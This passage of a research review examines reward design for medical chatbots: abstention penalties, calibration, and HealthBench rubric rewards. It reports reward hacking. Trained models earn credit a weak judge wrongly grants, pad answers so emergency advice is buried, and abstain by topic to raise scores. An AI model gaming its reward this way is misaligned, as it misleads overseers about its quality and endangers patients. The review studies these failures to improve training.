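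Liu and colleagues answer that three independent kinds of evidence support the same conclusion: the ratings, the choice of the best answer, and the fall in accuracy for ICSI patients. The first two are not independent, because they came from the same people looking at the same cases. The third was measured automatically, and it shows that GRPO made the model less accurate for some patients, not that doctors disliked a more accurate model.

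The reviewers chose the charted plan least often, even though it would have scored 100% on every automatic measure because the program treated the chart as the truth. This is a stronger sign that the doctors' judgements differed from the automatic scores, and it doesn't involve GRPO. The charted plan also came with written reasoning, which ChatGPT-4o drafted and specialists edited, so the presence of reasoning didn't set the models apart. The SFT model had learned to imitate explanations produced in the same way. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' answers were more complete.

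The feasibility scores had no meaningful correlation with the size of the dosing error, and plans with the right strategy or regimen scored within 0.07 points of plans with the wrong one. Even if a correct strategy were worth the full 0.07 points, GRPO's gain of 2.7 percentage points would have raised the average rating by only 0.002. Several plans may have been reasonable for most patients, or the specialists may have been rating how coherent an answer seemed. In either case, these ratings could not have detected the improvement that GRPO was supposed to have made.

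Like the comparison by Savage and colleagues, this study had no control model given further SFT on the same extra cases, so any harm to the explanations may not have come from the reward. Scoring four final decisions produced almost no gain in those decisions and none in doctors' ratings. There is also some reason to suspect that the explanations became slightly worse.

### Better results with clearer questions or a broader reward

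Training of this general kind can improve doctors' assessments. In the study by Savage and colleagues, physicians gave exam answers higher grades after DPO. Those physicians graded against an answer key and almost always agreed, so a modest gain was much easier to detect than it would have been in the infertility review.

A reward can cover the text as well as the final decisions. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o first listed the facts in each conversation. During training, Llama wrote three notes per conversation, and each note's reward was an F1 score combining the share of listed facts it included with the share of its claims that the conversation supported. Leaving out facts therefore lowers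 the reward, whereas it did not lower the score Tian and colleagues used, which was the share of claims that were true.

On new conversations from the same collection, the share of supported claims rose from 84% to 90% and the share of facts included rose from 65% to 69%. F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.78 on these conversations and from 0.75 to 0.79 on a separate set. These gains are larger than the infertility model's gains on its own reward, perhaps because a note with dozens of claims gives GRPO many more differences to learn from than four decisions do.

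The same GPT-4o-based checker provided the reward and these scores. No doctors rated the notes, but Jhaveri and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare them as a separate check. GPT-5 picked the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, but its choices were almost evenly split on factuality.

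## Rewards that charge for wrong answers and allow "I don't know"

The infertility reward gave 0 for a wrong regimen and would also have given 0 for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise the model's score. Developers can change this by penalising wrong answers or rewarding abstentions. The sizes of the penalty and reward determine how confident a model must be before answering scores better than abstaining. Such rewards have cut errors sharply in some experiments, but the models usually gave fewer correct answers too, and in one medical experiment the model stopped answering altogether.

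### Why a calibrated model makes errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining leads to false statements even when the training text contains none. The argument depends on calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often statements are true, so that about 70% of the statements to which it assigns a 70% probability are correct.

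Cross-entropy pushes a model towards calibration. If the model gives the statements above some probability cut-off less total probability than their frequency in real text, then scaling those probabilities up slightly, and the rest down, lowers the loss. Once no such rescaling helps, the total matches the frequency. This is a weak form of calibration because it compares totals at only one cut-off.

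Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday. The date can't be inferred from other people's birthdays, so a model that names one will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It could avoid the error by saying "I don't know", but if people in the training text usually state a date, giving that answer much more often than they do would raise the loss.

The general result compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If this misclassifies a share $m$ of the mixture, then

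$$\text{error rate} \ge 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the two totals described above. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. If the model can't tell true dates from false ones, $m$ is close to one half and nearly every date it writes is wrong.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the share that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many never appear. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

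The proof assumes error-free training text and users whose prompts resemble those in training. The birthday result also assumes that there is one way to write each fact and that no fact helps to predict another. Case citations and trial names come close to meeting these conditions, but much of medicine doesn't, because knowing how one drug works helps to predict how a related drug works. The result also covers only calibrated models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed table and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, so Kalai and colleagues don't consider hallucination inevitable after further training.

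### A penalty that sets the confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after further training mainly because of how developers test models. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One says "I don't know" to the other 400 and scores 60%. The other guesses, gets 80 of them right and scores 68%, but makes 320 false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

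Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth more than abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. For $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9. At 80% confidence, the expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1.0$, so the model should abstain. At 95%, it is $0.95 - 0.05 \times 9 = +0.5$, so the model should answer. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but the formula gives 3.)

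Developers can also give abstention a reward of its own. If abstaining earns $a$ and a wrong answer costs $w$, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{w+a}{w+1}$$

With $w = 1$, the most common choice, the threshold is 50% when $a = 0$, 65% when $a = 0.3$ and 25% when $a = -0.5$.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an open admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. By the formula, this sets the confidence threshold for answering at 100%, so only the penalty for drifting from the starting model encourages the model to keep answering. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in one factual test and 27.5% in a harder science test, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

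Other researchers vary the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question. *TIAR* (2026) criticises the fixed values +1, 0 and −1 for setting the threshold at 50% for every question. Its reward for abstaining falls from 1 on questions the model always gets wrong to −1 on those it always gets right. But at a success rate of $p$, abstaining earns $1-2p$ and answering earns $2p-1$ on average, so the threshold is still 50%, although the incentive is stronger on very easy and very hard questions. The same is true of the basic reward in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), before a further adjustment that depends on how training is going.

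### Medical exam questions

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards for abstaining on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. They added "I don't know" to the four options and used GRPO to train two small models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen (4 billion), on about 8,000 examples. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

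| Model and reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, untrained | | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 48% |
| Granite, −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 49% |
| Granite, −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 50% |
| Granite, 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 71% |
| Granite, 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | |
| Qwen, untrained | | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 71% |
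| Qwen, −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% | 61% |
| Qwen, −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 64% |
| Qwen, 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 67% |
| Qwen, 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 82% |

Neither model ever abstained at −0.5. This makes sense, because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, which is exactly the threshold.

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, but their table supports this only in part. With a reward of 0, Qwen's share of correct answers was about ten points lower than before training, and its share of wrong answers was unchanged. A reward of 0.3 cut both shares by 17 points. This trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, which is likely in medicine. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each point is about one question.

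Some other medical rewards don't penalise ordinary errors. The main correctness reward in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) gives a wrong answer to a medical question 0 if its format is correct and −1 if the format is also wrong. By contrast, *ConRub-Med* (2026) gives negative credit for incorrect content in longer medical answers. Its model averaged 51.5 on medical tests, compared with 49.3 for a model trained without negative credit. The second model had earned more reward during training, probably because a longer answer could collect more credit without losing any for mistakes.

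### Factual questions with documents to consult

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared three-valued rewards with the alternatives in a larger experiment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on a set of factual questions and tested on held-out questions with retrieved documents to consult. One comparison method, R-Tuning, is SFT with "I don't know" as the reference answer to unknown questions, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. In this experiment, a question counted as unknown if the model answered it wrongly in all 256 attempts.

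| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT on reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| +1, −1, and −0.5 for abstaining | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| +1, −1, and 0 for abstaining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +1, −1, and +0.5 for abstaining | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

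The two-valued reward almost eliminated abstention, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. When abstaining earned a reward of 0, the model made half as many errors as with the two-valued reward, and its accuracy was less than four points lower.

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their measure of success, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining would score slightly higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

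None of these models would suit a field where errors are very harmful. If a wrong answer does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a right one does good, every model in the table does worse than one that never answers. Training with a larger penalty might produce a more cautious model, but Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1 throughout.

### Training that never reaches abstention, or never leaves it

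Jha and colleagues' smaller model went from answering everything to answering nothing as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0.3. GRPO partly causes such abrupt changes. If all the sampled answers to a hard question are either wrong or "I don't know", the abstentions score above the group's average and become more likely. *KARL* (2026) finds that these groups dominate early training and calls the result an "abstention trap". Once every answer in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and the model stops learning from that question.

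Training can also leave a model that never abstains. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of competition maths problems, so the samples contained almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25, it got 66% right, 34% wrong and never abstained.

Jha and colleagues then replaced a random 30% of the reference answers in the training data with "I don't know", fine-tuned Granite on the result, and applied the reward. The model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They present this as halving the original error rate. But compared with the model that never abstained, its share of wrong answers was 8 points lower and its share of correct answers was 31 points lower. It would be the better model only if a wrong answer did about four times as much harm as a right one did good.

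*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such collapses mathematically and recommends that the model give an answer together with a stated confidence $q$. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a reward of this kind is

$$r = c - b\,(q-c)^2$$

The squared term, known as the Brier score, gives the model a reason to state its true confidence. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right and states a confidence of $q$, the term's expected value is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is lowest at $q = p$. The weight $b$ has to stay below 1. With $b = 2$, an honest answer at 30% confidence would earn −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

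### Checking the answers of an unchanged model

A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and use a separate component to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B with short factual questions.

In their reinforcement learning runs, the prompt stated a threshold $t$. A correct answer scored $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule multiplied by $1-t$. The alternative was to filter the original model's answers. They asked the model whether its answer was true, used 500 questions with known answers to convert the probability of "True" into a calibrated confidence, and showed the answer only if that confidence exceeded $t$. They also trained a selector to decide which answers to show, using 8,000 of the model's answers labelled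 right or wrong.

The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning. The score follows the rule above, so a model that never answers scores 0. The selector and the filter were calibrated on TriviaQA, which has a different set of questions from NQ-Open.

| Method | TriviaQA right / wrong / abstained | Score | NQ-Open right / wrong / abstained | Score |
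|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt only | 45.3% / 34.1% / 20.6% | −0.141 | 14.8% / 42.3% / 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 21.5% / 6.1% / 72.4% | +0.009 | 5.2% / 4.8% / 90.0% | −0.023 |
| Filter | 15.6% / 4.6% / 79.8% | +0.024 | 3.9% / 6.8% / 89.3% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 26.4% / 4.5% / 69.1% | +0.042 | 5.4% / 4.1% / 90.5% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector gave far more correct answers than the filter with about the same number of errors. It was also quick to train, with three runs taking less than two hours in total, compared with almost 24 hours for twelve runs of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs used only 504 questions and their results varied widely between random seeds, so they don't show that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention.

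On NQ-Open, at most 15% of the answers shown at a threshold of 0.85 should have been wrong, but 33.8% were graded wrong. Some of these may have been correct, because the grading program required an exact match and a partial review found that it had rejected valid answers. Correcting the reviewed cases still did not raise the selector's score above 0. A hospital would therefore need to calibrate its chatbot's selector on questions like those its own patients ask.

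### Abstaining by topic or by style

A model can earn a higher reward by abstaining without recognising its own uncertainty. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 90% of questions about common diseases and 40% of those about rare ones. If it learns to abstain whenever a question mentions a rare disease, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 65% to 90%, assuming equal numbers of each. With a threshold of 50%, this also raises its reward. But patients with rare diseases lose all the correct answers they used to get, and the errors about common diseases remain.

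As a basic check, a developer can test whether accuracy rises among the questions the model answers. Qwen's rose from 71% to 82% at a reward of 0.3. But when Jha and colleagues first taught Qwen to abstain on randomly chosen medical questions and then applied a reward of 0.1, it abstained on 21% and got only 65% of the rest right. Its abstentions evidently had little to do with which questions it could answer correctly. To rule out abstention by topic, a developer would have to make the same comparison within each topic.

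Wei and colleagues' R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems, which were not part of its training, although the original model had solved 83% of them. Some of these abstentions may reflect real inability, since ordinary SFT on the same factual data reduced accuracy on these problems to 16.3%. The model trained with the three-valued reward solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

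A legal model trained to abstain may instead learn to prefer short answers. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, made preference pairs from 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. They gave language models passages to answer from but left out the relevant passage half the time, and in those cases the preferred response was an abstention. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs with DPO only raised its accuracy at picking the preferred response from 59.3% to 61.9%, where chance is 50%. The researchers suspected that response length was interfering, since abstentions are usually much shorter than answers. After they rewrote responses to make the lengths more similar, the model reached 81.8%. Language models supplied the labels, no lawyer checked them, and the study didn't test the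 trained model's own responses.

There is also evidence that models contain information that could help them decide more accurately when to abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly ten models leaned towards answering or abstaining before they wrote their first word. When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the models leaned more towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time on average. But they also leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier that used selected internal activations made the decision whether to answer 12.2 points more accurate. The unanswerable questions, however, had no answer or lacked necessary information, which is different from having an answer the model doesn't know.

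### One penalty for every error

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats all errors alike. In medicine, the rule can therefore reward dangerous advice. Suppose a parent asks whether a baby with a fever and a rash can wait until morning, and the chance of meningitis is 5%. With $t = 0.9$, saying that the baby can wait has an expected score of +0.5, because it is right 95% of the time.

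The ranking changes if the penalties reflect harm. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a missed case and 1 for a needless trip to hospital, and half of the parents who get "I don't know" go to hospital anyway.

| Answer | Cost if meningitis | Cost if harmless | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It can wait until morning" | 100 | 0 | 5.0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "Go to hospital now" | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

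Abstaining is better than false reassurance, but its penalty is about three times that of sending everyone to hospital. The chatbot can be unsure of the diagnosis and still be clear about what the parent should do. A reward based only on the phrase "I don't know" would not capture this, so it should score the advice separately from the diagnosis.

Training should also penalise needless abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that without a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, a model refused many more of them and its accuracy dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 worked better than 0.5, and the model still did well on unanswerable questions. But applying the penalty requires someone to label which questions are answerable. This line of research has mostly used tasks where a program can check the answer or a premise is plainly missing (*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer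 Exists*, 2026), unlike questions such as whether a client should accept a settlement.

Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical, because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose instead stating a confidence threshold in each prompt, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. Their objection makes sense for a general benchmark but is weaker for a hospital's chatbot, which has one purpose and a known group of users. The clinicians responsible for the chatbot could set a high threshold for questions about drug doses and a lower one for questions about which department to call. A legal advice centre would also have to consider that a tenant who gets no answer may have nobody else to ask before a legal deadline passes.

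Such thresholds are useful only if the system follows them. When Terven and colleagues raised the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions that their best model trained with reinforcement learning answered fell by only 2 percentage points. With the separate selector, the share fell from about 41% to 21%, and the clinic could change the threshold without retraining anything.

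## Doctors' scoring checklists used as a training reward

Kalai and colleagues considered penalties based on real harm impractical. But doctors had already set penalties for many kinds of harmful advice in the rubrics they wrote for HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in May 2025. Researchers now use similar rubrics as training rewards. Small models score far higher on HealthBench after this training, but in two studies, language models judging without a rubric rated the original models' answers better.

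### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) report in *Health-SCORE* that 262 doctors from 60 countries and 26 specialties contributed to it. The conversations fall into seven themes, such as emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty. The criteria concern accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

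Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A grading model, GPT-4.1, reads the answer and decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. An answer "meets" a negative criterion by doing the harmful thing it describes. If criterion $i$ is worth $w_i$ points, and $s_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

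Suppose a woman writes that her left arm has suddenly gone numb and asks whether she slept on it. The rubric gives 7 points for telling her to get emergency care and 3 for asking about other symptoms, and deducts 5 for falsely reassuring her.

| What the answer does | Score |
|---|---|
| Sends her to emergency care but adds that it is probably nothing | (7 − 5)/10 = 0.2 |
| Sends her to emergency care | 7/10 = 0.7 |
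| Only asks about other symptoms | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| Only tells her it is probably nothing | −5/10 = −0.5 |

The rubric therefore sets an explicit penalty of 0.5 for one harmful sentence. Anyone who thinks 5 points is too little for false reassurance can argue for a different number.

The penalty can disappear when the score becomes a reward. In the standard formula given in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), any total below 0 counts as 0. If an answer gives the woman no useful advice, adding false reassurance therefore doesn't lower its reward.

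In *When Rubrics Fail*, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.61 on a sample of 500 HealthBench conversations. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, GPT-5 scored 46.2%. Both models date from 2025, and scores from late 2026 aren't always comparable with theirs because some newer evaluations deduct points for long answers. A successor test, HealthBench Professional (2026), uses about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench.

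### Doctors disagree about the same checklist

OpenAI also had doctors grade answers, to check GPT-4.1's verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, covering 34 criteria. Doctors who graded the same criterion for the same answer disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the doctors was 0.709. A grader that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.44, since doctors marked criteria as met 77% of the time.

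GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another, and both rates ranged from 55% to 75%. This supports using it in place of one doctor, but one doctor's verdict is not very reliable either. Disagreement was above average for emergency referrals (25.8%), where a wrong verdict could matter most.

Choosing different doctors would do little to reduce disagreement, because differences between graders explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest giving graders more complete cases, although missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

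Small disagreements about criteria can add up to a large difference in score. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, two doctors graded the same answers and agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts. Their scores for a whole answer differed by 0.235 on average, nearly a quarter of the full range. Averaging over thousands of conversations removes much of this noise from a benchmark result. Less of it averages out in training, because GRPO compares the individual scores of a handful of answers.

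The choice of grading model can also shift every result. For all 11 models tested in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a grader aligned with doctors' verdicts did. A training gain is therefore hard to interpret unless the same grader scored the model before and after training.

### Where the training criteria come from

Training needs rubrics for thousands of new questions, and doctors' time is expensive, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write them. The model receives a question and a reference answer and writes a list of criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, a second model, the judge, checks the chatbot's answers against the list. The judge can check each criterion separately and add up fixed weights (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for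 pitfall), or read the whole list and give one overall rating.

Any wording that meets the criteria earns the reward, but whatever the reference answer got wrong or left out can pass into the rubric.

Wang, Linus and colleagues (2025), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, had a language model write about 12 criteria for each of 2,082 medical dialogues. For each dialogue, the program gave the model similar cases and criteria retrieved from HealthBench as examples, excluding the Hard subset. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, with GRPO. Its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 7.0% to 27.5%, and to 37.3% with 28,000 dialogues.

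Yang and colleagues instead reused doctors' criteria. They grouped similar HealthBench criteria for one theme, health data tasks, and condensed them into 29 general ones, such as not inventing clinical information. A language model selects the relevant criteria for each conversation, about 11 on average. Using only these, rather than all 29 every time, raised Qwen3-32B's score on held-out conversations from 27.9% to 41.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 5.1% to 34.5%. Yang and colleagues report that models trained on the condensed criteria did about as well as models trained on the doctors' own. Putting the relevant criteria in the prompt also improved answers from GPT-5 and other models that had no such training, so some of the benefit is available without changing the model.

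Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct use of doctors' judgement in *ClinAlign*. They collected 7,034 medical questions from public chatbot logs, each with two answers, and had three doctors choose the better one. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. The doctors matched the original users' choices less often, 60% to 64% of the time. GPT-5.1 drafted criteria to explain the doctors' choices, one doctor revised them and another checked the revision.

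Training on these examples raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench Hard from 5.2% to 22.9%. Lyu and colleagues then distilled the criteria into 119 principles, which GPT-5.1 used to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with these rubrics scored 33.4%. The doctors' work cost about $15,000 and took 632 hours, or a little over five minutes per example, which seems short for two doctors to examine a list of 7 to 20 criteria.

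*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* used the heart-related part of the dataset published with *Rubrics as Rewards*. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on half of it, mainly to teach the answer format, and used the other half for GRPO. On 500 heart questions from HealthBench, accuracy rose from 0.362 to 0.502. Both of the original scoring methods produced smaller gains.

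| Method | Model | Source of the criteria | Test | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubrics as Rewards*, criteria checked separately | Qwen3-14B | Language model, from a reference answer | 500 heart questions | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| *Rubrics as Rewards*, one overall rating | Qwen3-14B | Same | Same | 36.2% | 41.2% |
| Heart-disease study, own reward | Qwen3-14B | Same | Same | 36.2% | 50.2% |
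| Wang and colleagues, 2,082 dialogues | Qwen3-4B | Language model, from HealthBench examples | HealthBench Hard | 7.0% | 27.5% |
| Lyu and colleagues, 7,034 examples | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.1, revised by doctors | HealthBench Hard | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Condensed from doctors' criteria | Health data tasks | 27.9% (all criteria) | 41.6% (relevant criteria) |

The heart researchers credit their larger gain partly to a bonus for questions with many criteria, which they say makes the model learn more from hard questions. That explanation is uncertain because all the answers in a GRPO group respond to the same question and share a rubric. If the bonus multiplied their rewards by a common factor, that factor would cancel when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The bonus could help only by changing the relative gaps between the answers' rewards.

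The results of Wang and colleagues look the most impressive, but they also show why HealthBench scores need careful interpretation. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored almost three times as high on HealthBench Hard as GPT-4.1, which graded the answers and scored only 13.2%, but it is unlikely to be almost three times as good a doctor. The breakdown by type of criterion suggests that the model learned mainly to give more complete answers. Completeness rose from 0.8% to 48.9% and accuracy from 24.1% to 38.1%, while communication quality fell from 57.5% to 42.1%. The training criteria imitated HealthBench criteria, so training rewarded the same kind of completeness as the test. Lyu and colleagues criticise this approach because it risks overfitting to the benchmark, though they report their own main medical result on the same test.

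### Learning what the judge accepts

A model can also raise its reward by finding answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model. Three models from different companies, none of them used in training, checked the same answers against the same criteria.

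Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, all three outside models rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% at the end, so much of the measured progress was no longer real. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving and reached 0.316.

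The judges' recurring mistakes were giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferring a statement that the answer never made, and accepting something that was only on the same broad topic. In the numb arm case, a judge might accept "see a doctor if you are worried" as advice to go to emergency care. The stronger judge made far fewer of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls credit for missing content "vacuous credit" and has the judge explicitly check for the required information or action, which improved results on several medical tasks.

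The choice of judge matters for the results above. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that in 37% of its verdicts it credited a criterion that most of the outside models rejected. Wang and colleagues used a closely related model as their training judge and GPT-4.1 for the final scores, so the improvement was not confined to the training judge. However, some of the training probably rewarded answers for things they didn't contain.

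Outside judges are a good safeguard but expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign that needs only the model itself. They put the rubric in the prompt, sample some answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. If training works, the model increasingly writes such answers without the rubric, and the gap narrows. In all four of their medical and science runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores. The weak judge's reward did not show this peak and was highest near the end of training.

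### Higher scores and worse answers

A perfect judge would not solve the problem if the rubric rewarded the wrong things. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, strong models preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they compared answers without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less correct, relevant and concise.

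*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal in a different way. It trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on rubrics for medical questions, then scored the trained model on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The first set contained criteria written for each individual conversation, like the training rubrics. The second, which was not used in training, contained general criteria that groups of doctors had agreed on, for example that an emergency referral should be clear.

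| | Conversation-specific criteria | Doctors' consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The usual HealthBench score rose by over five points while the score on the consensus criteria fell by more than half, so reporting only the usual score would have hidden the decline. Two language models that compared the answers without a rubric chose the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons. No clinician rated the answers, so the evidence against the trained model also comes from language models. But both judges came from different model families from the one used in training, and both favoured the untrained model.

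After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that a referral must not be buried in text. In another case, the advice to call emergency services first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. A checklist that gives points for each useful item encourages long answers, because an extra caveat may earn a point and rarely loses one.

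The researchers argue that length is a symptom rather than a cause. Cutting the trained answers by 42% did not change the consensus score. This doesn't fully rule out length, since answers four times as long would still be more than twice as long after the cut. Their main explanation is that adding up criteria lets an answer make up for missing important ones by meeting easy ones. They tested this by editing the untrained model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

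To fix this, they group criteria that have to hold together and give credit only when all of them are met. In the numb arm example, suppose that sending the woman to emergency care and not reassuring her falsely form one group worth 7 + 5 = 12 points, and asking about symptoms is still worth 3. An answer that sends her to hospital but says the numbness is probably nothing now scores 0 instead of 0.2. Without the reassurance, it scores 12/15, or 0.8. The false reassurance cancels the credit for the good advice, and mentioning hydration or sleep cannot restore it.

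Grouping recovered about 11 of the 28 points lost on the consensus criteria, but it makes the reward harder to learn from. If a group contains four criteria and the model meets each of them half the time, independently of the others, only one answer in 16 meets them all. About 60% of batches of eight answers would then contain no success, and those batches would give GRPO no training signal for that group of criteria. A developer has to choose between a reward that is easy to learn from and one that a model can't earn by meeting only the easy criteria.

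Plain supervised fine-tuning on responses released with the same rubrics avoided the collapse. It raised the HealthBench score from 26.1 to 35.1, compared with 31.9 for training on the sum of the criteria, and the consensus score ended above that of the untrained model. However, accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points. Fine-tuning had worked less well for Lyu and colleagues. They trained a model on 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote using the rubrics, and its score rose on the 3,000 training questions but showed no sustained improvement on new ones. The two experiments used different data, so they don't establish when fine-tuning on good answers is enough, but a rubric reward needs to be compared with it before anyone credits the reward with a gain.

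### Harms that no criterion names

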